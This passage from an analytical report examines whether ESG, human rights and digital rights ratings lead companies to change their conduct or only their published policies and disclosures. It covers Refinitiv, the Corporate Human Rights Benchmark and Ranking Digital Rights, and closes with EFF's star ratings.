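The companies that lost points and then published reports did not cut their carbon emissions more than others did. The companies whose scores had risen under the new rules made the largest cuts in carbon intensity (emissions relative to revenue). They had started from a much higher level, and in 2022 they still emitted more per dollar of revenue than the other companies had in 2018. By rewarding reporting, Refinitiv had moved points toward some of the heavier emitters. Many of them were probably in industries such as oil, where companies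 learned to report on carbon early because so many people asked for it.

Kiesel and Schnitzler's charitable explanation is that the companies that lost points had only just begun to write reports and appoint committees, and that lowering emissions takes longer. That may turn out to be right, but their data end in 2023.

### Is a new policy a real action?

Ferrantino and his co-authors take a more favorable view of the same event. They studied about 1,850 American companies from 2017 to 2021 and counted how often Refinitiv recorded a favorable answer to its yes/no questions. After the change, the share of "yes" answers was 11 percentage points higher on environmental questions, 19 points higher on social ones and 6 points higher on governance. Companies with few "yes" answers in 2018, which had the most to gain, improved more than the rest.

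The chapter describes these new answers as "real actions" because silence and an honest "no" both score zero, so a company that wants the points has to adopt the policy. This reasoning works if adopting a policy counts as acting. But the chapter classifies only 12 of the 110 yes/no questions in its analysis as measuring an output, meaning the result of a policy or effort. The other 98 concern inputs, such as whether a policy exists. The chapter notes that a company can change an input more easily than an output.

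The dates are also a problem, because the figures for 2017 and 2018 come from an old copy of Refinitiv's database, made before the rules changed, while those from 2019 onward come from a copy downloaded in 2024. On social questions, the share of "yes" answers was about 17.5 points above its 2017 level in 2019 and 22.7 points above it in 2020, so roughly three quarters of the increase had happened by 2019, the first year taken from the newer copy. For environmental questions, the proportion is about two thirds.

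Ferrantino and his co-authors suggest that companies had been using Refinitiv's online platform to correct their records. If so, many of the new "yes" answers reflect late disclosure of policies the companies already had.

The comparison between companies with few and many "yes" answers is less exposed to this problem, but companies with few "yes" answers have more room to improve, and any that had an unusually bad 2018 would tend to recover anyway. On some measures, these companies were slipping slightly behind the others in 2018. The authors reasonably say this makes it unlikely that they were already improving, but the same pattern would also appear just before a rebound.

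Their most persuasive result is that the share of "yes" answers on environmental questions rose by 13.3 percentage points at companies where institutional investors held an above-median stake in March 2020, against 8.9 points at other companies. Like the results for European customers at Sustainalytics, this suggests that companies respond to a rater when they think somebody important reads its ratings.

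Together, the studies of Refinitiv suggest that the new rules probably led companies to produce some extra policies and reports, beyond what an existing trend would have produced. This does not establish whether anyone followed those policies.

### How much of a score consists of promises

Companies could easily add policies and reports, but how much this mattered depended on their share of the score. LSEG doesn't publish everything needed to calculate that share, so Ferro, Marazzina and Stocco (2025) estimated it in *Uncovering ESG Ratings* by rebuilding the scores from the underlying data.

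The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict the score in each of LSEG's ten categories, and kept the 154 data items the model needed to do this well. They labeled each item as aspirational (policies, targets, reporting initiatives and other statements of intent) or performance (results a company has already achieved). They then estimated how much each category contributes to the total score.

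| Part of the score | From promises | From performance |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 17.8% | 11.2% |
| Social | 30.9% | 9.4% |
| Governance | 11.7% | 19.0% |
| Whole score | 60.4% | 39.6% |

Promises make up about 60 percent of the score, which happens to match the starting weights in the previous section's effort model. The social part depends on them most. All eight of the relevant human rights items were promises, so a company could earn full marks there without showing any results. Governance is the exception, mainly because its management items mostly describe what a company has already done.

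The 60 percent figure is rough. Ferro and colleagues could not observe each item's weight, so they split each category's weight according to the number of items of each kind. They also left out the deduction for scandals, and their data predate LSEG's 2026 model. But they cite a separate study by Guerrero and Viteri (2025) that found an even smaller role for results, with measures of outcomes and impacts contributing 18 to 37 percent of the total.

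A high share of promises would be harmless if companies kept them. Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, tested whether they did, using Refinitiv data on 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020. They gave each company a *promised* score, based on its reporting, policies, activities and targets, and a *realized* score, based on its measured performance and its controversies.

To avoid choosing weights for the items, they ranked companies within each industry and year. One company beats another only if it does at least as well on every item and better on at least one. A company's score is the number of companies it beats minus the number that beat it, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

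Companies with a promised score one standard deviation higher had Refinitiv ratings 0.33 standard deviations higher, while those with a realized score one standard deviation higher had ratings 0.05 standard deviations lower. MSCI and FTSE ratings were also higher for companies with higher promised scores, but their relation to realized performance was either negative or not statistically significant.

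Bams and van der Kroft also found that companies that promised more performed somewhat worse overall in later years, and did not perform better even after fifteen years. Companies did not follow through on labor practices, business ethics, supply chains or water use, but they did on wastewater. For greenhouse gases, promises made eight to fifteen years earlier were associated with worse performance, while promises from the last five years were associated with slightly better performance. The improvement was only 0.04 standard deviations, but it suggests that a kind of promise can become more reliable over time.

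Bams and van der Kroft's study shows convincingly that an investor can't use promises to identify the better company, but it is less convincing as evidence that promises change nothing. The study counts activities such as safety training as promises, because companies report them with a simple "yes" and can carry them out superficially. That is defensible, but a company that really trains its workers has done something. Companies with the worst problems also have the most reason to write policies about them. An oil company with frequent spills may write a long policy on spills and continue to have more of them than its competitors, but still have fewer than it would have had without the policy.

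Companies also have money at stake. In the same study, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with a cost of capital 0.05 to 0.24 percentage points lower. Investors who had signed the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment held more shares in highly rated companies and responded to the promised score rather than the realized one. A portfolio of the best-rated tenth of companies in each industry had emissions 40 percent higher than the market's. A finance director who wants a better rating therefore has good reason to begin with the sustainability report.

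### Why companies respond so differently

Not every company takes this advice. Companies rated by Sustainalytics responded only slightly on average, many industries barely reacted, and a fifth of the companies that Refinitiv penalized most still had no sustainability report years later. Interviews with managers help explain the variation.

Clementino and Perkins interviewed people at 18 companies in Italy for *How Do Companies Respond to Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings?* (2021). According to Kiesel and Schnitzler's summary, the companies mostly improved what they disclosed and did less to improve their performance. Some resisted the ratings altogether. How a company responded depended on whether managers believed a better score would bring material benefits and whether the rater's demands fit the company's existing strategy.

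The statistical studies found signs of the same belief. Companies whose shareholders and customers talk about ESG reacted more, and their managers have more reason to think that points are worth having. In the effort model, each point is worth more to these companies.

How well a rater's question fits a company's strategy probably determines what kind of response the company chooses, although this is harder to see in the numbers. A utility that already plans to replace its leaking pipes can use a question about water to argue for a bigger budget. A utility with no such plan passes the question to whoever writes its annual report, and the rater may record the same "yes" for both.

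Slager and Gond (2022) interviewed people at 60 international companies and found considerable ambivalence. According to Kiesel and Schnitzler, these companies often took symbolic steps to improve their ratings without changing their practices much, partly because of outside pressure and partly out of strategic calculation. Ambivalence fits the evidence better than cynical gaming of the raters does. A manager can doubt that a rating measures anything and still publish a policy to avoid explaining a low rating to the board, since the policy commits the company to very little.

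Managers may exaggerate in interviews how seriously they take sustainability, or how little they care about ratings, and neither group of companies is a random sample. But it would be surprising if so many managers had described their companies' response as mostly paperwork when it was not.

### When scores changed conduct

The best-known evidence that a rating can change conduct comes from KLD, a firm that rated American companies for socially responsible investors. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used KLD's expansion to companies it had not rated before. The companies had not asked to be rated, so the timing had little to do with their own plans.

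Companies whose first environmental rating was poor later reduced their toxic emissions more than other companies did. The effect came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and from those that still had cheap ways to cut emissions.

In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, a study of toxic emissions, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that in some circumstances companies also react when a rater covers more of their peers. If that is right, comparing rated and unrated companies can understate the effect of a rating, because some of the unrated companies are responding too.

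Part of the improvement Chatterji and Toffel found could be a rebound, since a company that gets a poor rating after an unusually dirty year will probably be cleaner the next. But a rebound would not easily explain why the improvement was concentrated in regulated industries and among companies that could cut emissions cheaply. The finding deserves as much weight as the null result from Sustainalytics, which concerns the same kind of toxic emissions.

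The two results are compatible because the companies faced very different events. At Sustainalytics, one criterion among dozens became slightly more important to a company that had been rated for years. KLD gave a company a poor environmental rating for the first time. KLD counted large toxic emissions against companies, and a new environmental policy would not have eliminated those emissions.

That suggests scores can change what companies do when they can't earn the points just by writing a policy. Companies report their own emissions, but American plants must by law report their toxic releases, and filing a false report is a much riskier way to gain a point than writing a new policy.

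Companies also improve their practices more when doing so costs less. Chatterji and Toffel found the improvement where companies still had cheap options, as the effort model predicts. Raters have little control over these costs. If companies have already made the easy reductions, even a well-designed indicator may lead to little improvement and mostly draw complaints about the rater.

Another condition is pressure from sources other than the raters. Companies in regulated industries had to worry about inspectors and possible new rules as well as KLD. The large emitters in Kiesel and Schnitzler's data lowered their carbon intensity even though Refinitiv had just raised their scores, so the rating is very unlikely to have driven the change. Kiesel and Schnitzler think institutional investors may have driven it, because they pay close attention to carbon intensity. Bams and van der Kroft found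 that companies were beginning to keep their recent climate promises, which also date from years when governments and investors were pressing them on climate. Where such pressure exists, it is hard to tell how much the score contributed.

Bad marks seem to prompt more change than good ones. KLD's poorly rated companies improved most, and at Refinitiv the companies that lost points reacted while those that gained them did not. But a bad mark only makes a company want to improve its score. The companies that Refinitiv marked down could raise their scores by publishing a sustainability report, and many did, but a report could not fix the problem that KLD's worst-rated companies had.

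## Policy points and practice points in human rights benchmarks

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark (CHRB) scores large companies in five industries where abuses are common: food and farming, clothing, mining and energy, electronics, and cars. The nonprofit World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) publishes it and bases it on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, companies should publicly commit to respecting human rights, look for harm they may be causing (*due diligence*), and remedy harm they have caused. The CHRB scores commitments and practices separately, so readers can compare the two, which an overall ESG score doesn't allow.

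### How companies earn points

The Corporate Human Rights Benchmark's *CHRB Methodology 2020* (2021) acknowledges that respect for human rights has no unit of measurement, so the benchmark uses proxies. Its researchers read what a company has published and use other sources mainly for serious allegations.

Under the 2020 rules, a company could earn up to two points on each indicator. If the criteria joined requirements with a capitalized OR, the company needed to meet only one. If they used AND, it had to meet all of them for a full point and got half a point for meeting some. It also had to meet the basic requirements before earning full marks for the advanced ones.

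WBA dropped this last rule in its *Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024), after complaints that the scoring was complex and hard to reproduce. Researchers now mark each requirement separately as met or unmet. If an indicator has one basic and one advanced requirement, a company that meets only the advanced one used to get at most a quarter of the points and now gets half. The new system is easier to check, but it also lets a company gain points by adding single sentences to its policies, each written to meet one requirement.

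For the latest round, published in January 2026, WBA applied only part of the new methodology. The table compares the weights in the full methodology with those in WBA's *Prioritized application of the CHRB Methodology* (2025).

| Area | Full methodology | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 5% | 8% |
| Board-level accountability | 5% | 8% |
| Management systems and culture | 15% | 25% |
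| Due diligence | 15% | 25% |
| Remedies and complaint channels | 20% | 34% |
| Practices, such as paying a living wage | 20% | not scored |
| Responses to serious allegations | 20% | not scored |

WBA left out the two areas that it labels "performance", and calls the change "strategic and temporary".

Policy commitments carry little weight in either version, but most of the other points also depend on what a company writes. Of the 65 requirements in the 2026 round, about 40 ask the company to "describe" something, such as how it trains workers or chooses suppliers. A false description is riskier than an empty promise, because it is already untrue when the company publishes it. But the researchers don't ask the workers whether the training took place. A company that has found no harm can earn the points for remedy by describing what it would do if it did.

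Global Child Forum scores about 1,800 companies on children's rights. It states that its *Corporate Sector and Children's Rights Benchmark* reflects "only what companies publicly disclose; not real-world compliance or impact".

The CHRB also requires most information to be less than three years old, but exempts policies. A company can keep its points for a good policy it published in 2015, but has to describe its supplier training again if its last description is from that year. Some of the gap between policy scores and practice scores may therefore come from companies that kept up the practice but stopped writing about it.

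### One commitment, word by word

The CHRB's first indicator asks whether a company commits to respecting human rights. In the full methodology it has two parts, a general commitment and a commitment to either the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. This invented sentence would earn both:

"The company commits to respect all internationally recognised human rights and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights."

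This one would earn nothing:

"The company strives to ensure that human rights are respected, and its commitments are informed by the UN Guiding Principles."

WBA publishes a list of phrases that researchers would typically accept, such as "adheres to" and "upholds", and phrases they would typically reject, such as "strives to ensure" and "recognises the principles of". For a clothing company, to which six of the nine policy indicators apply, the difference between an accepted sentence and a rejected one is about 0.8 points out of 100. In the 2026 round, WBA scored only the general commitment and made it worth 2 points.

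The list improves on LSEG's question of whether a policy exists, because a company that only "strives" to do something can fail to do it without breaking its word. But some of the distinctions are very fine: a policy "drafted in accordance with" a standard passes, while commitments "based on" the standard fail. A lawyer who had the list could quickly reword the second to pass. The examples also cover only the wording of the commitment, so they don't show researchers how to score a policy that makes a firm promise and withdraws it in a later paragraph.

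Companies also have time to make the correction. In 2020, they could post new statements on a dedicated CHRB website after receiving their draft scores. In the 2023 round, researchers based the drafts on documents public by 1 February and accepted new ones until deadlines in June and July, according to WBA's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2023* (2023). About half the companies engaged with the researchers on their drafts.

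### Serious allegations

In the full methodology, a fifth of the score depends on how a company responds when an outside source accuses it of serious and recent harm. One example is an accident that killed or seriously injured at least five workers after the company allegedly neglected safety. Researchers assess whether the company answered publicly, investigated and improved its systems, and provided a remedy, but they do not assess the allegation itself.

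A company with no such allegation gets the average of its other scores in this area. If it has 60 in every other area, its total is 60. If it faced an allegation and scored 80 for its response, its total would be 64, or 48 if it ignored the allegation. Ten allegations count the same as one if the company handles them equally well, because WBA averages the marks. These rules give companies a reason to deal with harm openly, but they also mean the score doesn't measure how much harm a company does.

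The 2023 round covered 165 allegations linked to 61 companies. Companies responded publicly to 80 percent of the allegations, but provided a remedy, or showed they didn't owe one, for only 20 percent. WBA found that companies with better scores for complaint channels and remedies also tended to respond better to allegations. This is some evidence that written procedures matter when something goes wrong, although researchers judged both the procedures and the responses partly from the companies' own documents.

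The benchmark's best-known embarrassment involved Rio Tinto, which scored 76.0 out of 100 in WBA's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2019 Company Scoresheet* (2021). Rio Tinto was still the CHRB's top-ranked mining company in May 2020, when it destroyed a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage site at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia. ALHR, an Australian lawyers' group, publicly called on the CHRB to strip the company of its status as a human rights leader. WBA attached a statement to the company's results and said in *CHRB response to the destruction of a 46,000-year-old Aboriginal heritage site* that it would be misleading not to mention the incident.

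Rio Tinto scored 43.9 in 2023 and 90.0 in 2026, when it ranked third among all companies. The increase is weak evidence about its conduct because WBA scored different things in the two rounds. Before the 2023 round, WBA had revised the criteria to put more emphasis on performance, and the highest score among mining and energy companies that year was only 65.9. WBA also capped Rio Tinto's score because of Juukan Gorge. In 2026, WBA did not score practices or allegations.

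Even a good predictor is sometimes wrong, so one disaster at a high-scoring company doesn't prove that the scores are useless. A proper test would compare companies' scores with the harm those companies later caused. Allegations are an imperfect measure of that harm, because many abuses go unreported and famous brands attract more attention. KnowTheChain's *Apparel and Footwear Benchmark Report 2021*, from a project that scores companies on forced labor, found that 54 percent of clothing companies faced allegations of forced labor in their supply chains and that 49 percent scored zero on the indicators most focused on workers. These totals don't show whether the low scorers were the ones facing allegations.

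### Promises and practices

The CHRB repeatedly finds that companies promise more than they practice. In 2020, 66 percent of companies committed to engage with stakeholders on human rights. In 2022, 71 percent scored zero on regularly engaging with the people their business affects, according to WBA's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark 2022* (2022). The 2022 round covered only three of the five industries, so the two figures are not exactly comparable. If they described the same companies, at least 37 percent would have made the commitment but scored zero on the practice.

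The same report found that, on average, 33 percent of companies wrote key issues such as child labor into their supplier codes and contracts. Only 11 percent worked with suppliers on those issues, and 2 percent assessed how many people they affected and disclosed their progress.

These gaps show that policy comes more easily than practice, but not that companies wrote the policies to earn points, because a company that had never heard of the benchmark might also write its policy first. Changes over time are more informative. *The state of play on business and human rights* (WBA, 2024) compares each company's first assessment since 2018 with its latest, up to 2023, using only requirements that had stayed much the same.

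| Area | Requirements met in latest assessment | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Policy commitments | 38% | +6 |
| Board-level accountability | 21% | +7 |
| Management systems and culture | 30% | +7 |
| Due diligence | 25% | +4 |
| Remedies and complaint channels | 28% | +6 |
| Practices | 15% | +4 |

Policy commitments did not improve far more than everything else, which suggests that companies were not mainly pursuing the easiest points. Practices improved by fewer points than commitments but started from only 11 percent, so they grew faster in relative terms.

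The pattern within each area looks less encouraging. The share of companies with a complaint channel for outsiders rose from 41 to 66 percent, but the share that published details such as how long a response takes fell by 6 percentage points to 14 percent. The share that identified risks in their own operations rose from 30 to 42 percent, while the share that showed how they acted on the most serious ones rose only from 16 to 18 percent. Companies made the most progress where they had to show that a process existed. They may have stopped once they had the easy points, or they may still have been at an early stage.

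### Promises that companies avoid

In the 2026 round, WBA found that 87 percent of companies put human rights in their supplier contracts, while only 39 percent committed to responsible purchasing. Responsible purchasing includes paying suppliers on time and avoiding last-minute order changes, which can force workers into overtime.

Both figures seem to concern text, so the difference between them may not be another gap between policy and practice. The 39 percent appears to come from a requirement that a company commit, in contracts or other binding arrangements, to buying responsibly. If so, companies are much more willing to write contract terms that bind their suppliers than terms that bind themselves. Both are easy to draft, but terms that bind the company could later cost it money.

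The top of the 2026 ranking also fits this explanation. Five of the ten highest-ranked companies got their lowest score on policy commitments, where points are supposedly easy to earn. The mining company Newmont, tied for ninth, earned only 25 percent there. Full marks would have added 6 points to its total and moved it up to fifth.

WBA's 2026 scoring covered much more than a general commitment to respect human rights. Companies also had to promise, for instance, that nobody would have to work more than 60 hours a week including overtime, and that they would remedy harm they had caused. A company that made only the general commitment would get 25 percent, the score Newmont received. In the earlier rounds, 44 percent of companies had committed to the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD guidelines by their latest assessment, but only 30 percent had promised to provide remedies.

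Companies that earned nearly all the other points probably cared about their scores but left these points unclaimed because they did not want to make the required promises. If so, a rubric can make policy points harder to earn by asking for promises that would be burdensome to keep.

### Does practice follow?

WBA has a reasonable case for rewarding commitments. It argues in its methodology that staff learn what management expects from a policy approved at the top, and that such a policy should lead to the other steps. A policy helps a purchasing manager who wants to turn down a dangerous factory, because the manager can cite it.

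In support, WBA found that companies which improved their management systems also tended to improve in areas such as due diligence and remedies. Progress on management systems accounted for 47 percent of the variation in progress elsewhere. But this analysis starts from management systems, so it doesn't test whether commitments lead to practice. It also compares changes over the same period, so it can't show which came first. Hiring a better report writer could have raised a company's scores in every area at once. A stronger test would compare companies that had similar practices in 2018 but different policies, and check whether those with better policies had made more progress on practices by 2023.

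WBA also points to 30 top performers that increased the share of responsible purchasing requirements they met from about 37 percent to 72 percent within five years. Across all 181 companies it assessed on purchasing, the average rose by only one point, to 12 percent, and the 30 companies account for almost all of that 12 percent. If WBA chose them for their high final scores, the selection partly explains their large rise. Their results show that companies can improve, but not that commitments usually lead to improvement.

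In the latest round, 80 percent of companies improved on their previous results, but WBA had just changed its scoring rules and dropped two areas, and the published results don't explain how it made the rounds comparable. WBA also picked the 105 companies from those it had assessed before, choosing the top 20 in each industry on a set of basic social indicators. It warns in its *Nature Benchmark Public Scoring Guidelines 2023* (2023) that these indicators are not "proxies for good performance". Because the 80 percent figure covers only companies that already scored well on them, it isn't evidence of whether weaker companies turn their commitments into practice.

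In KnowTheChain's 2026 benchmark, 45 food and drink companies averaged 15 out of 100 for their efforts against forced labor, lower than in the previous assessment, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Agri-food companies' business practices exacerbate vulnerability of millions of workers* (2026). Only the Australian supermarkets Coles and Woolworths scored above 50, and both are also in the CHRB's top ten. Overall, KnowTheChain's results suggest much less progress than the CHRB's, perhaps because the two benchmarks cover different companies and issues.

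Several former top performers were among the 20 percent of CHRB companies that stagnated or got worse in 2026. This may suggest that commitments don't reliably lead to lasting practice, but a falling score doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct. In 2023, WBA noticed that companies that had dropped more than ten places since their first assessment had stopped disclosing information on topics such as training and complaint channels. Some may have ended the programs, while others may have kept them and only stopped writing about them, in which case their scores would have fallen without any change in practice.

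### What made companies change

WBA's data suggest several causes besides the score. In countries with due diligence laws in force, the share of companies acting on supply chain risks rose by 11 points to 29 percent, while elsewhere it fell to 14 percent. Companies that investors approached through the Investor Alliance for Human Rights improved 15 percent faster than others. Of the fastest improvers, 90 percent had answered the CHRB's queries at least twice. But countries with such laws differ in other ways, investors choose which companies to approach, and a company that answers a rater's queries probably already pays attention to human rights.

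Companies' own accounts show that benchmark results reach the people who write policies. Hershey told WBA that it had reviewed gaps in its human rights work, "including those identified by raters and rankers", and refined several policies as a result. It updated its human rights policy in 2023. Fast Retailing, which owns Uniqlo, credited benchmarks such as the CHRB with helping to improve its due diligence. WBA published both statements as examples of leading practice, so they are not a representative sample, and companies have little reason to tell a rater that they rewrote a policy only to improve their score.

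None of this shows that the CHRB caused companies to treat people better or to write policies for points. WBA's trend analysis has no comparison group of similar, unscored companies. The benchmark's history could provide one, because the CHRB initially selected companies largely by market value and didn't assess electronics makers until 2019 or car makers until 2020. Researchers could compare companies just large enough to be included with those just too small, using evidence that doesn't depend on companies' own disclosures, such as factory inspections or wage records.

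## Privacy and digital rights indices that score published policies

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores technology and telecommunications companies in roughly the same way the CHRB scores clothing and mining companies. Published text matters more for privacy than for factory safety, because a privacy policy may be the only way users can find out what a company does with their data. RDR therefore has a better reason than most graders to reward disclosure, but it can't tell from the text whether a company does what it says.

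### From a sentence to a score

The current Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) rubric has 58 indicators on governance, free expression and privacy, divided into more than 300 questions called elements. Under RDR's *Methods & Standards*, a company gets 100 for an element if its public documents fully answer it, 50 if they partly answer it, and 0 otherwise. RDR leaves out elements that don't apply and averages the rest. As at Refinitiv after 2020, a company that publishes nothing on a question scores no lower than one that gives an unsatisfactory answer.

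One team of researchers collects the evidence, a second team checks it, and RDR's staff settle disagreements. Each company then sees its draft results and can contest them, but only by pointing to a public document. RDR announces a cutoff date well in advance and ignores anything published later. Companies can prepare before then because RDR publishes every question, along with guidance on what researchers look for and where. *Scaling research and impacting change* (Gutermuth, 2018) notes that the feedback also helps companies find policies they could easily disclose or improve.

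The indicator on data breaches, from Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 Indicators*, has three elements. The first asks whether the company clearly promises to tell the authorities about a breach "without undue delay". The others ask how it will notify affected users and what it will do to limit the damage. This invented sentence would probably earn all three:

"If a data breach occurs, we will notify the relevant authorities without undue delay, email every user whose information may be affected, and reset any exposed passwords."

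If all 58 indicators count equally, a company that had published nothing about breaches would gain about 1.7 points out of 100 by publishing a qualifying policy. It might not have to change anything else, since European privacy law already requires companies to report most breaches to regulators "without undue delay". The element also doesn't require a deadline, so a company that promises to report within 24 hours earns the same score as one that decides for itself what counts as undue delay.

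Other elements reward promises that outsiders can check. Phone makers earn points for committing to at least five years of security updates, and a customer will notice if the updates stop after three. Companies also earn points for promising not to sue researchers who report security flaws through the proper channel, and a researcher who is sued anyway can cite the promise.

### Ten years of scores

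RDR has revised its questions several times, so only some editions are comparable. The table uses the history in Ranking Digital Rights (2020) and the results of later editions.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | 31 | Highest score 65 |
| 2017 | 22 | 35 | Highest score 65, average 33 |
| 2018 | 22 | 35 | 17 companies improved; highest score 63 |
| 2019 | 24 | 35 | Most companies improved in at least one area |
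| 2020 | 26 | 58 | 22 of 24 improved on comparable questions |
| 2022, platforms only | 14 | 58 | Average rose slightly |
| 2025, platforms only | 14 | 58 | 10 of 13 improved; highest score 50 |

The 2017 and 2018 editions allow the cleanest comparison because RDR asked the same companies the same questions in both years. Seventeen of the 22 companies improved, which easier criteria can't explain, but they had also had a full round to study what RDR wanted.

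In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights added questions about algorithms and targeted advertising, which lowered many companies' scores by about five points. Nearly every company improved on the unchanged questions, according to the organization's *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020*. This pattern could arise because companies learn the rubric or because they need time to deal with a new subject.

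Companies also passed up some points on the new questions, although Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) had published drafts in October 2019, almost a year before the cutoff. RDR's *Executive summary* of the 2020 results reported that no company disclosed anything about assessing the risks of its targeted advertising to privacy or free expression. A company could earn points just by disclosing that it carried out such assessments, and RDR didn't expect detailed results. Among the platforms in the 2025 edition, only Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed such an assessment, and RDR found its disclosure unclear.

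As with the CHRB's commitment on responsible purchasing, a company that cares about its score might still forgo these points. Falsely claiming to have done an assessment is risky, and an honest assessment could produce an awkward document about the company's main source of income.

The 2025 edition again used the previous edition's questions. About 77 percent of companies improved, the same proportion as in 2018, though several gained very little. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*, Amazon gained 1.17 points in three years, less than the invented sentence about data breaches could add. Microsoft took first place with a score of 50, the same as in 2022, because X, formerly Twitter, fell from first to seventh after losing 14.62 points, the largest drop in the index's history. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which housed RDR at the time, described the overall results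 as stagnation in its *Ranking Digital Rights Index* press release (2025).

Telecommunications companies' average score rose from 29 to 34 in the 2026 edition, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) found that most of the measurable progress came from describing governance more openly. Nearly all of the twelve companies had published some principles or human rights commitments on AI. In *Signal vs. noise*, Ucciferri reports that their average score for transparency about algorithms was only 15 percent, and that most had no published policy on how they use or develop algorithms.

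### What companies changed after an edition

Data breach policies are the best-documented case of companies adding text. In the index's 2017 edition, Apple disclosed nothing about how it responds to breaches, but it had published something by 2018. Across the index, the number of companies with any such disclosure rose from three in 2017 to half of the 26 companies in 2020. Samsung had added one by 2025, stating that it would notify users and authorities without delay.

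RDR may have prompted some of these changes, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and gave companies a stronger reason to write about breaches. None of the results show that users now hear about breaches sooner. To find out, researchers would have to compare the dates companies discovered breaches with the dates they told users.

Publishing data takes more work than adding a sentence to a policy. In 2015, no company reported how much content it removed for breaking its own rules, and in 2020 seven did. A company has to count its removals to report them, but it doesn't have to change which posts it removes. YouTube released its first detailed such report days before the 2018 RDR index, too late to earn points for it. A company mainly interested in its RDR score would probably have published the report earlier.

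At least one change clearly affected users. The *Executive Summary* (2025) from Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) reports that Meta turned on end-to-end encryption by default for Messenger, so that only the people in a conversation can read it. RDR's rubric gives credit for disclosing this, and outside security experts can check the claim by examining the app. But RDR's account does not show that the index influenced Meta's decision.

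A company's score can fall for very different reasons, as Google's did in 2020 and 2022. In 2020 it lost points partly because it had begun requiring a government ID from some people opening a developer account, which made anonymity harder. In 2022 it lost points because its policies on subjects such as encryption in Gmail were out of date. Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues (2022), in *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard*, do not report any change in the encryption itself.

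A company's score can also rise while outside scrutiny of it weakens. The South African telecommunications company MTN climbed from sixth to second place in the 2026 edition, helped by substantial improvements to its policies. In the same period, it published more about its policies but left the Global Network Initiative, which independently assesses how its members handle government pressure. Its departure removed one way for outsiders to check whether MTN followed its policies.

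It is hard to say how much Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) contributed to these changes. In 2022, Google and the three Chinese companies were the only platforms that gave no feedback on their draft results. Google's score fell, but Baidu and Tencent each gained nearly three points, so companies could improve without engaging with RDR. RDR attributes the Chinese companies' later gains to a government crackdown on the industry and pressure from international investors. All three Chinese companies still disclosed nothing about how they respond to government demands for censorship and user data, where disclosure might reveal the most.

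The digital rights group Access Now has used the scores to ask companies for specific improvements. In October 2019 it wrote to all 24 companies in that year's index with one request each. *Stepping up to the challenge* (Oribhabor, 2020) reports that only 10 had replied publicly by March 2020. A reply didn't mean that the company had changed anything, and Access Now described the responses as a first step. When it wrote to 14 platforms about the 2025 edition, only Meta and Microsoft had answered by 20 October.

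### The Twitter case

Ranking Digital Rights ranked Twitter first among platforms in 2020 and again in the scorecard it published on 27 April 2022. Its *Press Release 2022 Big Tech Scorecard* (2022) credited Twitter's detailed content policies and moderation data. On 25 May, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for misusing people's data, according to MPR News' *Twitter will pay a $150 million fine over accusations it improperly sold user data* (2022).

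The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Twitter had asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use the same information to target them. Twitter's penalty came to about a dollar for each of the more than 140 million people who had supplied this information. The company was already under a 2011 order not to misrepresent how it protected users' private information.

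The timing makes RDR look worse than it should, because the misuse ran from May 2013 to September 2019 and had ended before the period that the 2022 scorecard covered. Earlier editions, published while the misuse was going on, are a fairer test. In 2018, Twitter disclosed more about free expression than any other company but less about privacy than most of its American peers, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018). An investor who read only the total score would have missed this weakness. But even the privacy score was not evidence of deception, since a company can publish too little without lying.

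RDR's 2020 rubric credits a platform for disclosing that it uses advanced methods to verify users' identities. Twitter asked for phone numbers partly to provide such a method. A platform could therefore earn the credit while misusing the numbers it collected.

Another indicator measures whether companies disclose why they collect user information. If Twitter's privacy policy had listed security as the only purpose for these phone numbers, a researcher would have had a clear but false answer to score. If the policy had openly mentioned advertising, the researcher could also have given it full marks, even though Twitter still mentioned only security when it asked users for their numbers. The FTC advises companies that a statement buried elsewhere on a website is unlikely to correct what users were told when they handed over their information.

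Researchers scoring disclosures could have caught the contradiction in the second case by comparing the policy with the on-screen messages. In the first case they would have found no contradiction, so an outsider would have needed to test the system, perhaps by giving Twitter a new phone number for security only and then trying to buy an ad aimed at that number. This test would take little work compared with scoring 300 elements, but someone would have to suspect the problem first.

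RDR was better at detecting the changes after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. X stopped describing who oversaw human rights, published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, and removed many older ones. It lost some points because it didn't publish a new report until September 2024, a month after the cutoff. But RDR also reports that X eliminated its human rights team and complied with a larger share of government demands, so this time its conduct worsened along with its disclosure.

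Twitter's 2022 score did not reflect how easily a new owner could undo the policies that had earned it, because RDR's rubric had no element for whether a commitment would survive a sale. RDR's staff did warn in the press release that Musk's purchase might threaten Twitter's progress.

### Stars for resisting government demands

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, used a much simpler rubric. Its *Who Has Your Back?* reports, which began in 2011, gave companies stars for how they handled government requests for user data. The 2013 edition had six stars, one each for requiring a warrant before handing over the contents of messages, telling users about requests, publishing transparency reports, publishing guidelines for law enforcement, defending users' privacy in court, and defending it in Congress.

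Companies adopted many of these practices. Apple earned one star in 2013 and all six in 2014, when several of its competitors also got full marks. The stars may have helped, since journalists and customers could easily understand them. But in June 2013, between the two editions, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American government surveillance, and technology companies had to convince customers around the world that they were not helping with it. Companies could use the star criteria to decide how to respond, but the stars were probably only part of their motivation.

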